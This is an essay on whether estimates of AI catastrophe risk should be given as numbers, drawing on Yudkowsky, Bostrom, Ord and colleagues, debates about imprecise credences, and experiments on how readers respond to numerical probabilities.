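The fielder is still subject to the laws of probability. Suppose someone offers him $10,000 if the ball lands in a certain square, or $10,000 if a die comes up six. If he prefers the die, he is treating the square as less than one-sixth likely. If his choices fit no consistent set of probabilities, he will accept combinations of bets that are certain to lose, which philosophers call Dutch books. For example, a person who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, loses 20 cents whatever the weather. Yudkowsky accepts that people are open to Dutch books,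 but he thinks catching the ball is more important.

He therefore advises people who have only a gut feeling not to put a number on it in most cases. Calling a feeling "one in a thousand" won't make events that feel that way happen one time in a thousand, because the brain isn't that well calibrated. The number may also be worse than the feeling, since the brain can use a feeling in ways it can't use an invented number. He says this is why he generally writes "maybe" and "probably" instead of "40%" and "70%".

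The rule has limits. Yudkowsky says almost any real numerical basis is likely to beat a vague feeling, because humans are terrible statisticians. He also grants that putting feelings into numbers can expose mistakes such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things both happening to be more likely than one of them alone. But he warns that finding an inconsistency may not show how to fix it.

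The ball example favors his argument because a fielder has years of practice and finds out within seconds whether each attempt worked. Nobody has had practice with superintelligence, so it isn't clear why a gut feeling about it should be better than a number.

Yudkowsky himself gave a good reason to distrust such feelings. In his chapter on the dangers of AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he spends much of the opening on how badly intuition deals with minds unlike our own. He describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil in which the subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once, but retold stories about God as if he were in one place and did one thing at a time. Other subjects heard the same stories about an imaginary superintelligent computer called Uncomp and made the same kind of mistake, though less often. If people picture a superintelligent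 machine wrongly even when they know better, their feeling about how dangerous it is may be wrong too, and the error would remain whether they expressed that feeling in numbers or in words.

### The collider and the lottery

Yudkowsky wrote his essay in response to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that physicists were about to switch on. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. Physicists had published papers showing in several ways that it couldn't, but a speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks (apparently the Oxford conference where Sandberg and Bostrom collected their survey) argued that the papers might be mistaken. He gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theory, the model or the calculations contained a flaw, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if they did. Multiplying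 these gives a risk of at least one in a million, or at least 6,700 expected deaths in a world population of about 6.7 billion.

Yudkowsky would have accepted this reasoning without the figures. He agreed that the papers could be wrong, but he thought the speaker had invented the numbers and that they made a shaky argument seem authoritative. He would have preferred to discuss whether to ban physics experiments whenever nobody can be absolutely certain they are safe. People discussing that general rule would be more likely to remember past experiments and notice what else the rule would forbid.

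He also complained that the figures made it seem that another safety paper might settle the matter, when the same doubt would apply to any paper. He wrote that the speaker would have given the same numbers whatever physicists had published, adding that he couldn't be sure of this, "but it has a probability of 75%".

The 75% was presumably a joke, but one commenter found it useful. He said that without it, he would have guessed that Yudkowsky felt more strongly.

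Further work could reduce the doubt, though Yudkowsky is right that no paper could reduce it to zero. If a second team checked the result by a different method, the danger would remain only if both teams were wrong, which is less likely than one team being wrong. How much less likely depends on whether they rely on the same theory. With a rough number, people can at least discuss how much a second check is worth.

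Yudkowsky then admits that his own attitudes are inconsistent. He would be much more alarmed by a lottery with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the collider, which suggests he puts the collider's risk below one in a million. But he also wouldn't claim that he could make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once, which suggests he puts the risk higher than that.

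In a second example, he says he would worry more about a lottery with a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world than about a device that would destroy the world if the God of the Bible existed. Yet he doubts he could make a billion independent statements as risky as "There is no God" and be wrong only about once.

He doesn't know what to do about this. He compares it to having two maps of the same place that disagree, and says that changing one to match the other wouldn't make either more accurate.

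### What the critics replied

The economist Robin Hanson, who also doubted that one AI project could get ahead of the rest of the world, replied that most reasoning about social matters doesn't begin with concrete numbers, so Yudkowsky's rule would stop him from ever using them there. He recommended picking a number "out of the air" and revising it at the slightest sign that it conflicted with your other numbers, which he called a powerful discipline for finding errors.

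Hanson thought the main danger was anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the number they started with. Another commenter thought this counted against his advice, because if people can't overcome anchoring, they would be safer not picking a number at all. Hanson's method requires someone who will move from 40% to 5% when the reasons change, which may be embarrassing for a person who has already published the 40%.

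Someone else defended the speaker's multiplication in a comment, arguing that people are bad at combining probabilities by feel. Their direct feeling that the collider will destroy the world may be much stronger than their feelings about the two separate steps would justify. The commenter thought it better to guess the probability of each step and multiply them than to guess the answer directly. This is a good reply to the idea that the direct feeling is always more reliable, since Yudkowsky agrees that people make conjunction errors.

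The most ambitious reply came from an anonymous commenter who argued that Yudkowsky's preferences about the collider and the lottery go round in a circle. Here is the argument, slightly tidied:

1. Write down a million statements, each of which Yudkowsky believes as firmly as he believes that the collider is safe. By his own account, more than one of them is probably false.
2. A machine picks one statement at random and destroys the Earth if it is false. Call this the list. Its risk is more than one in a million, so Yudkowsky would rather face the lottery, whose risk is exactly one in a million.
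3. Now change the lottery slightly. The machine first draws a number between 1 and 1,000,000. If it draws 500,000, it destroys the Earth only if the collider would have done so. If it draws any other number, it runs the lottery as before. Yudkowsky fears the collider less than the lottery, so he should welcome this change.
4. Do the same with number 499,999 and another statement from the list. He is just as sure of that one, so he should welcome this change as well.
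5. After a million such changes, every number leads to a statement and the lottery has gone. What remains is the list, which he said in step 2 was worse than the lottery.

If each change were worth a cent to him, someone could use what economists call a money pump, charging him $10,000 to turn the lottery into the list and charging him again to turn it back. He would end up with the original lottery and less money.

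To use invented figures, suppose ten of the million statements are false, so the list carries a risk of one in 100,000. Each change then raises the risk very slightly, although it feels like an improvement to Yudkowsky. By the end the risk has grown tenfold.

The argument assumes that he prefers the collider to the lottery only because of how likely each is to destroy the world. Another commenter suggested a different reason, which is that a doomsday lottery requires somebody to build a machine that can destroy the world, and machines often switch on by accident. The lottery might then be riskier than its official odds, so he could consistently fear it more than the collider.

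This defence works for the collider but not for the God device. That device is also a machine for destroying the world, so it could go off by accident as easily as the lottery. Yudkowsky still fears the one-in-a-billion lottery more, though he admits he would be wrong more than once in a billion such statements. So the circle seems real in that case, provided he feels the same way about other statements he is equally sure of.

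The money pump shows that at least one of Yudkowsky's judgments is mistaken, but not which one. To that extent his remark about the maps is a fair answer, and he had conceded the inconsistency before anyone described a pump. But someone with two conflicting maps is better off knowing that they conflict. Yudkowsky discovered his own inconsistency by comparing his feelings with explicit odds, more or less as Hanson recommended.

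The anonymous commenter also suggested that Yudkowsky's estimate of how often he would be wrong might be his honest opinion, while his calm about the God device came from overconfidence. To test this, Yudkowsky could imagine lotteries with longer and longer odds until he would rather stop the God device. If that happened at one in a trillion, he would be acting as though he were at least a thousand times surer than he thought he should be. The test is neat, but people may not reliably feel the difference between a billion and a trillion.

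Yudkowsky answered in the comments that anyone can invent more than a million unfounded stories, and no one can consistently give each a probability far above one in a million. But it is also extremely hard to be right a million times in a row. He wanted a rule of conduct that guarded against both overconfidence and people who make up disasters and say, "you can't know I'm wrong".

This difficulty is worst for very small probabilities, with which, as one of the critics said, people have very little experience. Estimates of AI catastrophe are usually higher. Most people can remember plenty of things they thought were about 20% likely, some of which happened. Yudkowsky also meant his advice to cover figures like 40% and 70%, but we can learn little about those from the collider example.

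### What MIRI wrote before Bostrom's book

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI mostly follows the advice in his essay. He writes that AI is probably the hardest global risk to discuss. Researchers can't consult actuarial statistics for it, as they can for asteroid strikes, or use a well-confirmed model to put a tiny upper limit on the risk, as physicists do for accelerator accidents. He adds that this makes AI catastrophe "more worrisome, not less". Bostrom, who edited the book with Milan Ćirković, made the same contrast with asteroids in his interview with Faggella seven years later.

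The chapter does contain a probability in its opening pages, but it concerns genetics rather than AI. If a biological adaptation needs ten genes, and each is present in half the population independently of the others, only 1 organism in 1,024 will have all ten. Yudkowsky calculates this from the assumed gene frequencies by multiplying one half by itself ten times.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky says he can't make a precise calculation of the speed of AI progress from a confirmed theory, but his opinion is that sharp jumps in intelligence are "possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". He is evidently willing to take a position, and "dominant" suggests a credence above one half, but he doesn't give a figure.

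He is less clear about whether people will solve the problem. In a draft of the same chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) discusses "Friendly AI", his name for AI deliberately built to have benevolent goals. He says there are vaguely plausible reasons why humans might find it impossible, but he thinks it more likely that the problem is solvable and no one will get around to solving it in time. He compares two ways of failing without saying how likely success is. His view is consistent with a 30% chance that the problem is impossible, 60% that it is solvable but solved too late, and 10% that it is solved in time, but also with chances of 1%, 2% and 97%.

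Yudkowsky had another reason for not predicting catastrophe. He thought "What will AIs do?" was a bad question, because "AI" covers an enormous variety of possible minds. He compared the problem to building a bridge. An engineer only has to design one bridge that she knows will carry at least 30 tons, and she can leave a safety margin. She doesn't have to predict whether an arbitrary structure would carry that much. He thought AI researchers should likewise look for a design that they have good reason to expect will behave well, instead of guessing how AIs in general will behave.

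That is sensible advice for a designer, but a government deciding whether to allow construction doesn't know which design somebody will choose or whether the builders will be careful. It has to judge the whole range of likely projects, and a probability would help it do that.

*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) sets out the case for MIRI's work without giving a probability of catastrophe. It says that human survival "would become unlikely" if superintelligent machines found better uses for the energy that people need, but doesn't estimate how likely they are to do so. It also says that predicting whether things will go well or badly isn't the institute's job, because intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed.

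This is a poor reason for leaving out a number. A 40% risk isn't a fixed outcome, and the difference between the risk with and without safety research would be a good measure of how much the institute could hope to achieve.

Not everyone at the institute disliked numbers as much as Yudkowsky did. The same paper lists better methods of probabilistic forecasting among the things that could improve humanity's chances. It cites a 2009 conference paper by Stephen Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and others, whose title proposes replacing storytelling about AI with probability distributions. But when Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote a general introduction to the intelligence explosion in 2012, they stated their main claims in words. They saw a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They wrote that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion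 "could" destroy everything we value.

"Could" is the vaguest of these words. A reader can guess that a "substantial" chance is more than 5%, but "could" applies to almost anything that isn't impossible. The MIRI researchers used their vaguest language for the outcome that worried them most.

### Later statements

Yudkowsky still held much the same view in 2021, when he wrote an essay criticising attempts to predict when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. He said he had avoided translating his intuitions about dates into probabilities because he feared the probabilities would be stupider than the intuitions. But he admitted that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median date well before 2050. If other people can infer a rough number from his behaviour, he has made the sort of implicit bet that Bostrom's endnote describes.

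MIRI had no general rule against asking for numbers. Also in 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked there, sent a survey to more than a hundred people working on long-term risks from AI and received 44 replies. He asked for the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, either because people had done too little technical safety research or because AI systems didn't do what their operators intended. Yudkowsky had warned against informal numbers of just this kind.

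In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares flatly predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their prediction doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build one. They argue that some features of the future are easy to predict even when the details aren't. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water without knowing where each molecule will go.

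Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2006 about how a person could be very sure of an outcome without a model of the steps that lead to it. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and he can confidently predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns.

In both examples, however, the confidence comes from experience. People have often seen ice melt, and Yudkowsky knows what his friend is trying to do. With superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that nearly all the goals such a machine might have would end in human extinction, and readers who doubt that argument won't find the prediction easy.

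The book also shows that an author can avoid percentages and still sound certain. "Everyone dies" is a much stronger statement than "a 60% chance that everyone dies", and readers would at least know from the percentage how much doubt the author had.

### How this differs from Bostrom's reason

Yudkowsky agreed with Bostrom that nobody could calculate the risk. In another comment, he also wrote that he avoids numbers he can't calculate, on the theory that "making up random numbers will produce random decisions".

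Bostrom didn't draw that conclusion. In 2002 he defined the probability of a risk as "the best current subjective estimate" of it, so for him a judgment without data could be a legitimate probability. Yudkowsky wrote that people who can't use probabilistic tools to shape their feelings shouldn't dignify those feelings by calling them probabilities. By that standard, Bostrom should not have published the 25% floor. The survey averages in *Superintelligence* would also be suspect, because averaging gut feelings doesn't make them better founded.

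The two reasons also apply at different moments. Bostrom's reason still allows a person to form a credence and state it with a warning. Yudkowsky worries that forming a number does harm even if it stays private, because the person will start reasoning from the figure and stop listening to the intuition behind it. If Yudkowsky is right, Bostrom was wise to leave out a number only if he hadn't already settled on one.

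"Random" seems too harsh a word to apply to every informal estimate. If someone who has studied the arguments for years says 20%, that figure may be badly wrong and still do better than chance. Yudkowsky's case depends on how well people's stated probabilities match what happens, and on whether their unstated feelings do any better. Researchers can test the first by asking people for numbers and comparing them with outcomes. They would struggle to test the second, because they can't score a feeling until the person has said or done something definite. Better evidence about forecasters could therefore answer much of Yudkowsky's objection. Bostrom's would remain, because even a forecaster with an excellent record has no way to calculate the risk from superintelligence.

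## Does deep uncertainty justify giving no number?

The best case for giving no number comes from the final chapter of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom writes that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign". In other words, we don't know whether increasing them would be good or bad. Smarter researchers, for instance, would be more likely to find a way to control a superintelligence, but they might also build one sooner. Bostrom recommends searching for crucial considerations, which could overturn our view of what is desirable. He warns that missing even one could make our best efforts as harmful as those of a soldier fighting on the wrong side.

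If that is our situation, any probability of AI catastrophe reflects only the considerations found so far. Bostrom thought that few people had looked for them and that important insights might be easy to find. One discovery might change the estimate from 70% to 5%, so a published figure would mostly reflect how far the research had got that year. He admits in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and adds in an endnote, "I don't know which ones."

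Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth shows that a missing consideration can make even a range badly wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how he used the Earth's temperature and the way heat flows through it to conclude that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which produces heat inside the Earth. The true age is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times his upper limit.

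But it doesn't follow that Kelvin should have kept quiet. Once physicists found that radioactive decay produces heat, they updated the models quickly, helped by knowing what the old ones assumed. A person can also hold a credence she expects to change. Suppose she thinks next year's research has a 40% chance of raising her estimate to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 30%, even though she is sure she won't believe 30% a year from now.

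### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord and his colleagues give a way to include doubts about an argument in the estimate itself. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A safety report usually gives only P(X given A), the probability of a disaster if the report's argument is sound, because its writers assume that they haven't made a mistake. To take some invented figures, suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is seriously flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost exactly 1 in a million to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million,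 and about 90% of it comes from the chance that the physicists made a mistake.

This matters more when the calculated risk is smaller. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report's figure of one in a billion becomes just over one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. He may have been right about what the theory implied, but nobody can be that sure the theory is correct.

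Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into three kinds:

- The background theory can be inadequate, as Kelvin's was.
- The theory can be fine while the model leaves something out. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.
- Somebody can get the sums wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

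This division makes P(A) a little easier to estimate. Someone who is 80% sure of the theory, 70% sure of the model if the theory is right, and 95% sure of the calculation should give the whole argument a 53% chance of being sound (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95).

Bostrom had found a mistake of this sort before. Before physicists switched on an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a safety analysis put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom published a paper showing that the analysis had relied too much on the Earth's survival so far. They corrected for this and gave a new limit of one in a trillion per year. So when Bostrom found that someone else's estimate had left something out, he replaced the number with a better one.

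Ord and colleagues accept that their own correction could be wrong too, which raises the worry that the doubts never end. But even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% is enough to raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million. Doubting the method moves the estimate part of the way back towards the original figure, but doesn't make an estimate impossible.

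### The same sum for AI

Suppose a reader of *Superintelligence* puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% if Bostrom's argument is sound. She gives the argument a 10–60% chance of being sound. If it isn't, she puts the risk at 1–30%, because something else might go wrong. These numbers are invented, and the table combines the extremes of the two ranges.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Risk if it isn't | Overall risk |
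|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | about 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 35% |
| 60% | 1% | about 48% |
| 60% | 30% | 60% |

Her answer is "somewhere between 9% and 60%". Doubt lowers her estimate because she started from 80%, whereas doubt about the collider argument raised an estimate that was tiny.

The range is wide partly because she has little idea of the risk if Bostrom is wrong. If she gives his argument only a 10% chance of being right, raising her estimate of that risk from 1% to 30% almost quadruples her total. Ord and colleagues call this the hardest term to estimate, and it is easy to neglect. A flaw in Bostrom's argument would not show that superintelligence is safe, but a critic who finds one may stop there. Even if Robin Hanson is right that no single project could take over, for example, people might still lose control to many competing systems, a possibility Bostrom discusses in a separate chapter.

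The range still rules out some estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Nobody who accepts her inputs can agree with either. To bring the risk below 1%, she would have to be nearly 99% sure that the argument is unsound, even if she thought there was no other danger. That is a strong claim about a subject in which everyone is supposed to be radically uncertain.

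Ord evidently didn't think possible flaws in an argument were a reason for giving no number. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, in 2020 he estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, of which AI accounted for about 10 percentage points.

The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* reduces a set of synthetic forecasts to a single figure, about 1.6%, by taking their geometric mean. The geometric mean of two forecasts is the square root of their product, so for forecasts of 1% and 49% it is 7%, while the ordinary average is 25%. Someone who thinks each of the two is equally likely to be the true risk should use 25%, because the formula for *P(X)* is a weighted ordinary average. The essay's results include a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. That adds at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the ordinary average, which must therefore be well above 1.6%. Uncertainty about the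 inputs is therefore not a reason to quote a figure that low.

### One number or a set of them

Philosophers disagree about whether a perfectly rational person could have a range of probabilities for something, such as 9% to 60%, instead of a single number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a stranger in the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next thing to be toothpaste? There are no statistics on such bags, and 54% seems as arbitrary as 18%.

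The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks a person with such unspecific evidence should hold a set of credences, one for each assignment of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. On this view, more brainpower wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't determine a single number.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If each hidden side is either starred or blank, the chance of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on how many hidden stars there are. Joyce's view would let a person keep all four probabilities until she learns more.

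Elga replies that this would allow people to behave foolishly. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%. He offers her two bets, one right after the other, and tells her about both in advance. The dry bet wins her $15 if it stays dry and loses her $10 if it rains. The rain bet wins her $15 if it rains and loses her $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees her a $5 gain.

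Anyone with a single credence in rain will take at least one of the two bets, because the dry bet is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60%, and the rain bet is worth taking if it is above 40%. But her range runs from well below 40% to well above 60%, so neither bet is clearly good or clearly bad. It seems she is allowed to refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee her $5.

Elga considers several ways she could avoid this. She could bet as if her credence were 45%, the midpoint of her range, but she would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which makes the range pointless. She could narrow her range when she refuses the dry bet, but refusing it teaches her nothing about the weather. Or she could refuse the dry bet and plan to take the rain bet. Elga objects that when the rain bet arrives, its payoffs are the same as if she had never been offered the dry bet,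 so a person who cares only about money has no reason to keep to the plan.

Some philosophers aren't persuaded by Elga. Isaac Levi accepts that she may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can choose rationally over a series of bets. Planning seems a better answer than Elga allows, since she can see before the first bet that refusing both is worse than taking both. But Elga is right that only her resolve would then stop her from refusing the second.

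Another drawback of imprecise credences is that a forecaster who says "9% to 60%" is harder to hold to account than one who says "30%". People who score forecasts want a strictly proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster can expect her best score only by reporting what she really believes. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem showing that no such rule exists for imprecise credences.

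The dispute matters less to an author than it may seem, because neither philosopher's view is a reason to give no number. Elga is describing perfectly rational agents, which authors are not, and he allows that two of them could have different credences on the same evidence. An author who agrees with him could aim for a single figure and print "around 30%", while one who agrees with Joyce could print a range.

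Giving no number would withhold nothing from readers if the evidence allowed every value from 0 to 100%. Levi thinks it is sometimes rational to be as indeterminate as possible, but anyone who starts with the full range has trouble learning from evidence. The usual rule, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to update each credence in the set separately. Suppose a safety test gives a result that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A credence of 10% then rises to 18%, and one of 80% rises to 89%. But 0% and 100% don't change, so the full range never narrows.

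Bostrom was certain enough to give a rough range. He writes in the book that superintelligence would create "a substantial existential risk", and also that it would be "overly pessimistic" to be confident that humanity is doomed. He had therefore ruled out probabilities near 0% and near 100%.

People who defend imprecise credences don't usually claim total ignorance either. DiGiovanni defends indeterminate beliefs in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). In *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented*, a separate exchange about AI forecasts, he worries that people will mistake his view for the claim that we can never call one thing more likely than another.

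### Doing without credences

Some critics think credences of any kind, sharp or imprecise, are the wrong tool for questions like this. The machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani argues in *The Credence Assumption* that nothing obliges us to have them. People who disagree often appeal to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Masrani replies that only people who have assigned credences can suffer these losses.

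Masrani says much the same about Cox's theorem, which shows that, on certain assumptions, any measure of belief has to follow the laws of probability. One of those assumptions is that every belief comes with a real number attached. He declines to make that assumption and suggests that he can still make decisions without it.

He is happy to use probability for poker, but for important decisions he prefers to talk to people, brainstorm and take advice. He compares this to evolution because people invent options freely and criticism weeds out the bad ones. He thinks a fixed formula can only choose among options somebody has already thought of.

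Masrani is right that people who reject the assumptions of Cox's theorem needn't accept its conclusion. But the objection he quotes is to representing a belief by "a single value", so it doesn't rule out giving a range. His point about new options is more useful. A committee that spends all day debating whether a design has a 20% or a 30% chance of disaster may never think of a safer design.

Eventually, though, the committee has to decide whether the design has survived enough criticism. Bostrom thinks people will probably get only one chance with superintelligence, so they can't build it first and criticise it after seeing what goes wrong. How much criticism is enough depends on how likely a fatal flaw is to remain, so the committee makes the kind of implicit bet that Bostrom's endnote describes.

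*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use rough and contested probabilities because they have nothing better. People made such decisions long before anyone talked about credences, as Masrani could reply, but numbers make it easier for them to notice when they have treated the same risk as serious in one decision and negligible in the next.

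People can also quickly turn a gut feeling into a rough range. In *Bayesian Mindset*, Karnofsky imagines a ticket worth $100 if a prediction comes true. The most he would pay for it gives the bottom of his range, and the least he would sell it for gives the top. His example is whether fully self-driving cars will be on sale by 2030. He is sure he wouldn't pay $80 for that ticket or sell it for $20, so he starts with 20% to 80%.

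A person could estimate her credence in human extinction from AI by comparing that risk with doomsday lotteries instead of tickets, as one of Yudkowsky's critics suggested. If she would rather eliminate the AI risk than a lottery with a 5% chance of killing everyone, but would rather eliminate the lottery if its chance were 70%, her credence is between 5% and 70%.

Some people who reject these numbers imply a low one themselves. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, found two speakers who thought it invalid to assign a probability to AI doom. According to its summary, they objected that the scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms or on intentions that machines can't have. An unknown mechanism is a reason to be uncertain. But if a scenario requires something that machines can't have, its probability is zero, so the second objection amounts to an estimate.

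### Knowing the risk and knowing what to do

Bostrom's remark about uncertain signs is about what people should do, which can be unclear even when they know how large the risk is. He discusses whether it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before or after advanced nanotechnology, which is also dangerous. Of the two, only a superintelligence could protect people from the other.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk from superintelligence is 20% and the risk from nanotechnology is 10%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people face both dangers, and the total is 10% + 0.9 × 20%, or 28%, so on these figures they should hurry to build superintelligence.

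Bostrom also gives several reasons to think that superintelligence would become less risky over the decades, mainly because researchers would have longer to learn how to control it. If waiting halves the risk to 10%, the total risk with nanotechnology first is 10% + 0.9 × 10%, or 19%. The advice is now to wait, even though the lowest achievable risk has barely changed, from 20% to 19%. Bostrom's own emphasis shifted in this direction. In 2002 he recommended getting superintelligence early, but in the book he calls the extra time for research a very strong consideration against extremely early arrival.

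People can also know what to do while having little idea of the risk. Suppose that the reader whose range was 9% to 60% expects a research programme to remove a tenth of the risk, whatever it is. The programme would change her range to about 8% to 54%. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so someone who saw only the endpoints might think she didn't know whether the programme would help. But the risk is lower with the programme on every credence in her set. This is one reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the lowest and highest values leave out part of what a person believes.

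*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* uses a similar threshold. It argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology we can't be confident of surviving would justify urgent research and precautions. Her lowest figure is 9%, so she doesn't need to narrow the range before acting. She still has to judge that the risk is above 1% and decide which precautions would help.

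Choosing whether to act is harder when some credences in a set imply that the action helps and others imply that it harms. DiGiovanni thinks that we may often be in this position, and so be clueless about the long-term effects of what we do. A 2026 forum poster who shares Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, isn't worried by this kind of argument, because it relies on imprecise credences. But a sharp credence doesn't help much here. If a policy is 50% likely to cut the risk by five points and 50% likely to raise it by five, its expected effect is zero, and a shift to 51% in either direction would decide for or against the policy on almost no evidence.

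Bostrom was less uncertain about his two recommendations, more strategic insight and a larger base of support. On the same page as the remark about signs, he says that we can be relatively confident they would do good. His rough numbers would have helped readers more with the choice between hurrying and waiting than with these recommendations. In the nanotechnology example, that choice depended on how large each risk was and how fast one of them would fall.

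## Do numbers mislead readers more than words do?

An author who has a rough number may still withhold it because she fears readers will think it more exact than it is, a problem known as spurious precision. She may also fear a framing effect, in which readers react to how she words the risk. "A 20% chance of extinction" could alarm someone who would find "an 80% chance of survival" fairly reassuring, though both describe the same risk.

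Both worries are about how readers behave, so researchers can test them. To confirm them, researchers would have to show that readers misunderstand numbers more than they misunderstand the words the author would have used instead.

### Do figures create an illusion of rigor?

American intelligence agencies have often preferred words for the first of these reasons. A 2007 intelligence estimate on Iraq said that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

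Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, knew of no direct test of this worry, so they turned it into three predictions. If numbers create an illusion of rigor, then decision makers who see them should be:

- more willing to approve a risky plan
- more strongly swayed by the analyst's judgment, whether it favours the plan or not
- less willing to wait for more information.

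They tested these predictions in survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They registered their hypotheses in advance so they couldn't pick whichever result looked best afterwards.

The respondents who saw numbers were less willing to support the proposed actions and more interested in gathering information, the opposite of the first and third predictions. The researchers concluded that their results "roundly contradict" the illusion-of-rigor hypothesis. Perhaps people who read a figure such as 60% also think of the 40% chance of failure, which they can overlook when they read "a good chance".

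Having to produce numerical estimates themselves did make respondents more overconfident. But Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes of training improved officials' judgments.

This experiment should apply fairly well to a one-off event, since researchers can observe how people react to a figure whether or not the event happens. The implication for AI is less clear. The respondents became warier of a proposed action, so the effect of a printed probability might depend on the proposal. It might make readers more cautious about building a superintelligence, or less willing to support an expensive ban on building one.

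### How much information do words lose?

If a forecaster who says 63% is no more accurate than one who says "likely", the extra precision in her figure is spurious because it gives readers no information. One textbook on intelligence asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from conveying greater conviction.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analyzed 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The forecasts, made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015, answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

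They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 60% chance that Syria's president would lose power by a certain date would score (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if he did, and 0.6², or 0.36, if he didn't.

They then made the forecasts vaguer and scored them again. For example, to imitate a scale of "low", "medium" and "high", they replaced every forecast between 67% and 100% with the midpoint, 83.3%. The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

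| Scale | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official intelligence phrases | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three categories | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two categories | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The losses for superforecasters look worse than they are, because their scores were often already close to zero. If a superforecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. With two categories, her forecast becomes 25% and her score 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as large but still quite good.

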